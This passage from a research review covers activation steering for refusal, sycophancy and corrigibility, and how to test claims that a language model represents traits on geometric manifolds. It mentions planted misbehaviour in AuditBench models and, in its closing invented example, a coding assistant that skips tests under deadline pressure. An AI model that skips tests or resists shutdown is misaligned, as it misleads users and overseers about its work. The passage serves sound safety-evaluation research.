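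The difference between the standard and cleaned vectors was largest for refusal. Unsteered Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests. The standard vector, which was meant to strengthen refusal, lowered this to 36% to 44%, while the cleaned vector raised it to 88% to 98%. Llama refused 62% without steering, 24% to 52% with the standard vector and 74% to 76% with the cleaned one. Reversing the sign of the standard vector did not fix the problem, since in one layer of Qwen the reversed vector gave 68% refusals, compared with 98% for the cleaned vector. On the sycophancy task, cleaning helped only a little, mostly by reducing the harm that steering did to honesty.

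However, the size of the failure depends on the set-up. In a separate comparison on Qwen and Llama, the standard vector gave refusal rates of 92% and 86%, and cleaning raised these to 100% and 94%. In the same comparison, a refusal vector built by another method reached 100% without cleaning. The two vectors were almost at right angles in Qwen, so refusal seems to occupy more than one dimension.

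Cleaning the vector reduced side effects but did not remove them. On 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, Qwen wrongly refused 4% without steering, 16% with the standard vector, and 11% with the cleaned vector. The team ran this test at a steering strength of 1 but used a strength of 5 for its main refusal results, so it is unclear how often the model would wrongly refuse harmless requests at the strength that gave the largest gains.

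The mathematics explains why the later layers are sensitive to sharp directions, but not why the response so often goes the wrong way. The team suggests that these directions track surface features of the prompt, such as its wording or format. Its remedy still steers along a straight line. Neither this study nor *Curveball Steering* compares its method with the other's, so some of Curveball's advantage might disappear against a cleaned vector.

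### Choosing an intervention and testing it

A straight vector is a sensible first choice when an engineer wants more or less of a trait and has clear examples of both. It requires only one addition per token and can work with little data. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* used 20 pairs of examples per task, though Raval and colleagues generated thousands. The engineer can keep the vector if its effect grows steadily with strength and few prompts shift the trait in the wrong direction. It should also be compared with an instruction in the system prompt, which may work just as well.

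If steering has the right average effect but reverses on many prompts, removing the sharp part is a repair that takes under two minutes per layer on one graphics processor. Capping suits a model that behaves well most of the time and fails when it drifts out of a normal range.

Fitting local vectors makes sense when the failures form groups. A vector for corrigibility might work on questions about software updates but fail on questions about shutdown. The engineer could then build a vector for each group, or use Curveball, which adjusts the steering automatically but has to compare every new activation with up to 2,000 stored ones. Either option is worth the extra work only if it improves steering on prompts not used for fitting.

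Fitting a curve like the one Wurgaft and colleagues fitted through weekdays requires intermediate values. For willingness to accept shutdown, an engineer could create these values by having judges score answers from 0 to 100. Because the judges would determine the order, people would need to check that steering to the middle of the curve produces answers they also consider intermediate.

Whichever method they choose, engineers should measure the target effect on full answers, at the strength they intend to use. Multiple-choice letters and first words are poor substitutes, as shown by the nearly identical first words from cleaned and standard vectors. The scoring method also affects the result. For unsteered Mistral, a keyword-based classifier counted 12% of answers to harmful requests as refusals, while a language model judge counted 52%.

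Evaluations of steering should compare the steered model's fluency with the unsteered model's on the same prompts, because an absolute score doesn't show how much steering reduced it. Knowledge tests are not enough to detect changes in unrelated behaviour, as Tang and colleagues found. Evaluations should also test other safety behaviours and responses to harmless requests that look harmful. They should include questions where the model has nothing to confess, since honesty steering in AuditBench led models to admit to misbehaviour unrelated to the misbehaviour planted in them.

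The rate of reversal has to be measured separately because the average effect can be positive even when many prompts reverse. Suppose steering raises the probability of a corrigible answer by 40 points on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 20 points on the rest. The average gain is 22 points, but the model has become less corrigible on almost a third of prompts. Measuring the rate therefore requires comparing the steered and unsteered models on each prompt. If none of 100 representative prompts reverses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is still about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a reversal.

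## Checking a claim about the shape of a representation

An engineer can measure what steering does without knowing how the model represents the trait, but an auditor may have to sign a stronger statement, such as "this model represents X on this manifold and uses it". That statement contains three claims: the activations contain information about X, the activations for different values of X form a particular shape, and the model's behaviour depends on where an activation lies on that shape. A study can have good evidence for one of these and little for the others, so an outside reviewer should test them separately.

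### Writing the claim down first

A reviewer should ask for the claim in writing before anyone plots activations. The claim should specify the model version, the layer, the token, the kind of prompt, the range of values, the projection to fewer dimensions, the amount of smoothing and the expected shape.

Each analysis choice that isn't fixed in advance gives a researcher another chance to find a pattern by luck. Suppose someone looks for a ring of weekdays in a model with 32 layers, checking three tokens per prompt and plotting every pair of the first five principal components each time. That makes 32 × 3 × 10 = 960 plots. If seven points fall in random order around a centre, they match calendar order in 14 of 5,040 possible arrangements (seven starting days, two directions). About three of the 960 plots would therefore show the days in calendar order even if the model had no such ring.

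Researchers also tend to assume that a behaviour is organised in whatever unit their method reveals. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the choice of unit (neuron, feature, circuit, shape or trajectory) as a hypothesis.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of layer. On the weekday questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B gave the seven day names 74% of the next-token probability. Gupta and colleagues suspected that such prompts might force the model into discrete days, so for their main tests they used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", where the day names got 2%. They then repeated the measurements on the original questions.

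### Scoring rival shapes against each other

A ring on a plot is weak evidence that a representation is circular if a line or a set of clusters would fit the same activations as well. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) developed supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) to compare how well different shapes fit. The method has four steps, illustrated here with calendar dates.

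1. The researcher labels each activation with a number, from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December.
2. They pick a candidate shape and calculate the distance *d* that it implies between each pair of labels. Between 1 January and 31 December, a line implies a distance of 1 and a ring a distance of almost 0. Clusters imply a distance of 1 between any two different labels.
3. A regression finds the linear projection *W*, from activation space to three dimensions, that best reproduces these distances.
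4. The researcher applies *W* to activations *x* that the regression did not use, and computes the stress

*S* = Σ (‖*W*(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)‖ − *d*ᵢⱼ)² / Σ *d*ᵢⱼ²

A perfect match has a stress of 0. Tiblias and colleagues report −log *S*, so a higher score means a closer match. A score of 2.27, for example, means the projected distances were off by about 32% of their typical size.

The researchers compared seven shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, a ring, a discrete ring and clusters. Each prompt gave a date, time or duration for each of three people and asked a question whose answer was one of their names. Durations fitted a logarithmic line best in all eight models tested, which had 2 to 70 billion parameters. Dates fitted a ring best in seven of the models, and famous events of the twentieth century fitted a semicircle best in six. The researchers caution that the logarithmic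 line could come from their dataset, because its duration labels were logarithmically spaced.

The best shape also depended on the question. When the same sentences about birthdays were followed by a question about seasons, the activations at the end of the prompt formed clusters instead of a ring. A claim that a model "represents dates on a circle" is therefore incomplete without the token and the task.

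SMDS often gives several shapes similar scores. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B, the ring scored 2.27, the discrete ring 2.21 and the semicircle 2.15, which correspond to errors of 32%, 33% and 34%. Ordinary cross-validation rarely separated the best shape from the next two or three. When Tiblias and colleagues resampled their data 500 times, the best shape was statistically distinct on every task but one. Resampling the same prompts can show that a small gap is stable, but the gap is still small and may not hold on other prompts.

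The exception was a question about warm and cold months, on which six of the seven shapes got identical scores. Two groups of points fit almost any shape, so SMDS can't identify the shape of a trait that is simply on or off. It also needs labels, and it can only compare shapes that somebody has proposed. Tiblias and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model may keep several equally valid shapes and use different ones for different tasks.

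### What chance and the projection would produce

Researchers can compare a score with chance by shuffling the labels and running the method again. When Tiblias and colleagues did this for dates in Llama-3.2-3B, the ring's score fell from 1.93 to 1.00. For times of day in Qwen2.5-3B, it fell only from 1.04 to 0.98, so the ring hardly beat chance even though it was the best of the seven shapes.

The shuffled scores also suggest that scores for different shapes aren't directly comparable, because a ring tends to score higher than a line by chance. Suppose the labels are spread evenly and the activations project to a shapeless round cloud of whatever size gives the lowest stress. The expected score for a ring is then −log(1 − 2/π), or about 1.0. For a line, with a shapeless spread in one dimension, it is −log(1 − 4/(3π)), or about 0.55. The shuffled tests produced scores close to these, 0.81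 to 1.00 for rings on dates and 0.47 to 0.52 for lines on durations.

By chance, a ring scores almost half a point higher than a line. On dates in Llama-3.2-3B, the ring beat the line by 0.41, so this comparison alone is poor evidence that the year closes into a loop. Both shapes scored far above chance, so the model clearly represents the order of the dates. A fairer test would compare each shape with its own shuffled score, but Tiblias and colleagues published shuffled scores mainly for the best-scoring shapes. Reviewers could also check directly whether late December lies next to early January.

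A shuffled baseline can be too easy to beat, because shuffling destroys more than the structure being tested. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) measured how far the leading directions of different model families overlap. The overlap was 0.698, compared with 0.025 when the researchers shuffled the words. A stricter baseline, which kept the size of each word's displacement and randomised only its direction, gave 0.636. Only 0.063 of the overlap, or about 9%, was evidence that the directions themselves agreed.

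Activations also tend to share one strong common direction, so they all lie in a narrow cone, where even unrelated points can look similar. *Context Is King* (2026), a study of how prompts change the geometry of concepts, subtracts the average activation before measuring anything, then shuffles which label goes with which real average. The shuffled data keep the cone, the lengths and the angles, and lose only the match between labels and positions. With seven items, as with the 960 plots, 14 of the 5,040 possible orders describe the same ring, so even a perfect ring can't get a *p*-value below about 0.3%.

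The projection can also create shapes, a problem neuroscientists have met in recordings of brain activity. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warn that dimensionality reduction methods optimise particular statistics of the data and can produce simple but misleading pictures. For example, *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes phantom oscillations, which are waves that appear in principal components although the data contain no oscillation. They can arise because the data change smoothly over time or space.

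This could affect the semicircle found for the years of the twentieth century. If activations drift smoothly from 1900 to 1999, the first principal component may follow half a cosine wave, cos θ, and the second a full wave, cos 2θ. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting one against the other gives an arch. An arch of years may therefore show only that neighbouring years have similar activations. SMDS uses labels rather than principal components, but smoothly drifting data would still contain an arch that SMDS could detect.

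Some shapes come from the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that how often two months appear near each other in text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this regularity produces a ring of months in word-embedding models, which assign each word a list of numbers based on the words around it. The ring remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network is a common control, and one of four in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026). It would detect shapes caused by the architecture but not this ring, because an untrained network has learned nothing from text.

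### A visible shape is not evidence of use

If language statistics alone can produce a ring of months, finding the ring is weak evidence of what a model does with months. Tiblias and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B had a better-formed ring of dates than Llama-3.1-70B (3.27 against 2.91), but it answered 36% of the date questions correctly, about what guessing among three names would give. The larger model answered 93% correctly. Better-formed shapes went with higher accuracy across the three Llama models that beat chance (a rank correlation of 0.51), but there was no relationship across the three small models in the main analysis (−0.03).

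In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, with refusal as their example.

- **Association.** A classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse. This supports "refusal is decodable from this layer" and doesn't support "this layer computes refusal", since an earlier layer might affect both the activations and the answer.
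- **Intervention.** Researchers change the activations and the model refuses more often. This supports a claim about the effect of that change under the conditions they tested. It doesn't show that they found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new jailbreak.
- **Counterfactual.** For one prompt on which the model gave a harmful answer, researchers ask what change would have made it refuse. An answer applies to that run only, unless they also have a model of how the parts depend on each other.

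A plot of a manifold, an SMDS score and a classifier's accuracy all belong to the first level. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret about half of them as claiming more than their evidence supports. They judged this from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the figure is better evidence of unclear wording than of wrong results.

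Tiblias and colleagues also added random noise to Llama-3.2-3B's activations at the date, only within the plane that SMDS had found. Accuracy fell as the noise grew, while the same noise in random subspaces with fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses information in that plane, but not that the information forms a ring, because noise would also disrupt a line or clusters in the same plane.

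Testing the shape requires moving activations along it. If the claim is right, moving an activation to the position for March should make the model act as if the date were in March, and an equally large push off the ring should not. The line-breaking study ran this kind of test by swapping average activations. Wurgaft and colleagues' search backward from the desired outputs is a stricter test because its objective didn't include the curve.

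Values between the fitted points are the most informative. A continuous ring through the seven weekday averages would look the same at those seven points as seven separate states arranged in a circle, so an experiment that tests only those points can't distinguish the two. Gupta and colleagues tested between the days by measuring how much a small change to the layer 2 activation altered layer 28. They found seven regions of low sensitivity, one around each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. To check whether this simply reflected the seven day names in the vocabulary, they excluded those names from the output, and the pattern weakened but remained.

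Even a successful intervention leaves several explanations open. In an example from Hu and colleagues, temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops the birds singing at once, but they recover if the region is permanently destroyed. The effects differ because sudden silencing also disrupts other regions downstream. Language models present a similar problem because later parts of a network can partly compensate when researchers switch off an attention head. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish causal relevance (changing this part matters) from causal role (this part does a particular job). To establish a role, researchers have to predict which later quantities should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same.

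### Repeating the test, and what a general framework leaves out

A reviewer should then repeat the analysis on new prompts and on other models. Gupta and colleagues fitted the weekday plane to a random third of about 49,700 excerpts from web text and analysed the rest. They also made six copies of each excerpt, changing only the day, to separate its effect from that of the context. When they repeated their sensitivity test on other models, Llama and Mistral showed the seven-part pattern for pushes in every direction tried, but in GPT-2 XL the pattern was clear mainly for pushes along the ring.

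The survey by Barez and colleagues sets out five dimensions for evaluating any claim about a model's internals. A manifold claim could meet them as follows.

- **Attribution faithfulness.** If a method assigns importance to parts of the model, its scores should match the effects of changing those parts.
- **Completeness.** The reviewer measures how much of the behaviour the manifold accounts for, including the prompts on which it fails.
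- **Stability.** The result should survive new random seeds, small changes in settings and paraphrased prompts.
- **Causal validity.** Removing the manifold's subspace should disrupt the behaviour, keeping only that subspace should preserve it, and other behaviours should barely change. The survey scores the last point as the effect on the target divided by the sum of the effects on all tested behaviours. If removing a subspace lowers the target score by 30 points and three other scores by 2 points each, the specificity is 30/36, or 0.83.
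- **Human interpretability.** People should predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better with the explanation than without it.

The last dimension would be a good test of the main argument for geometry, that a curve is easier to understand than a long list of features. Researchers could give one group the curve and another the features, then compare the two groups' predictions.

None of the five dimensions tests the shape itself. If a researcher removes a plane from the activations, the score for causal validity is the same whether they claim that the plane holds a ring, a line or five clusters. The survey was written for features, circuits and steering vectors, so a reviewer of a manifold claim has to add the comparison with rival shapes and the test of moving along the curve. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that their pass marks are somewhat arbitrary and that testing all five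 dimensions is resource-intensive.

### The same checks for features and curves

| Check | Claim about a feature | Claim about a manifold |
|---|---|---|
| State it first | The dictionary, the feature, and texts on which it should and shouldn't fire | The layer, token, projection, smoothing, range of values and shape |
| Compare with rivals | Broader and narrower labels for the same feature | Lines, rings and clusters, each with its own chance score |
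| Compare with chance | Random directions, and labels for a dictionary trained on random structure | Shuffled labels that keep the lengths and angles |
| Use new prompts | Texts outside the set used to write the label | New wording, and values left out of the fit |
| Intervene | Raise and lower the feature, and push equally hard in other directions | Move along the curve, and push equally far off it |
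| Repeat | Look for the feature in a dictionary with another seed | Refit the curve on other prompts and other models |

Claims about features are usually easier to refute. If someone claims that a feature fires only on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, one text about bread on which it fires strongly refutes the claim. In practice, labels are looser, and a researcher may respond to the counterexample by widening the label, so a reviewer should insist on the original wording. Even a label that passes doesn't establish that the feature is one of the model's own units, since dictionaries trained with different random seeds differ. Joshi and colleagues add that automatically written labels can score well even on random structure.

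A claim about a manifold is easier to refute in principle, because a single curve gives a prediction for every value along it. But the person fitting the curve has more choices to make, and can respond to a failed prediction by changing the layer, adding a dimension or smoothing less. A failed prediction is strong evidence against the claim only if those choices were agreed on beforehand.

### An example with an invented trait

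Suppose an auditor suspects that a coding assistant skips tests when the user mentions a close deadline. This example and its numbers are invented. Without any intervention, the assistant skips tests on 60% of tasks when the deadline is an hour away and on 10% when it is 30 days away. A research team claims that at layer 16, on the last token of the deadline, the model represents the time remaining on a curve with logarithmic spacing, and that the position on this curve controls how often the assistant skips tests.

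The team registers this claim and two rivals: a straight line in hours, and two clusters ("urgent" and "not urgent"). It writes the deadlines in several ways, such as "in three hours", "in 180 minutes" and "by 5 p.m.", so that the curve can't just reflect the digits in the text. It leaves some values out of the fit, including 27 hours, which is about halfway between one hour and 30 days on a logarithmic scale. For 27 hours, the claim predicts a skip rate of about 35%.

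The auditor then takes 20 prompts with a 30-day deadline, moves their activations to the position for 27 hours, and runs each prompt 20 times. With 400 runs, the margin of error on the overall rate is about 5 points. But an overall rate of 35% would fit both accounts, because a model with two states might switch to "urgent" on half of the prompts and skip tests 60% of the time, while staying at 10% on the other half. So the auditor has to check the rate for each prompt. On the curve account, the model skips tests in about 7 of 20 runs on a typical prompt, while on the two-state account it skips them in about 12 runs on some prompts and about 2 on others.

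Several results would count against the claim:

- The prompts split into two groups. A single feature for urgency would then describe the model better than a curve.
- An equally large push off the curve raises the skip rate by as much, so the curve has no special role.
- Sentences such as "the film lasts three hours" fall on the same curve, and moving them along it also changes how often the assistant skips tests. The curve would then represent durations in general, and the team would have to withdraw its account of deadlines.
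- A curve fitted to the deadlines in minutes puts them in a different order from one fitted to the deadlines in hours.

If the claim passes these checks, the auditor could sign a statement that names the version of the assistant, the layer and the published curve. In it, the auditor could report that for English coding requests with deadlines between one hour and 30 days, moving activations along the curve changed the skip rate by the predicted amounts, and that pushes of equal size off the curve changed it by no more than a stated margin. The auditor should also list the prompts for which the skip rate changed in the opposite direction from the prediction.

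The auditor could not certify that this curve is the only cause of skipped tests, because an angry user or a long list of tasks might have the same effect through a different part of the model. They also could not certify that the assistant will behave well if someone holds it at the 30-day end of the curve, unless they test that separately on full coding tasks. If the developer trains the assistant further, the team has to rerun the tests on the new version before the auditor's statement can apply to it.
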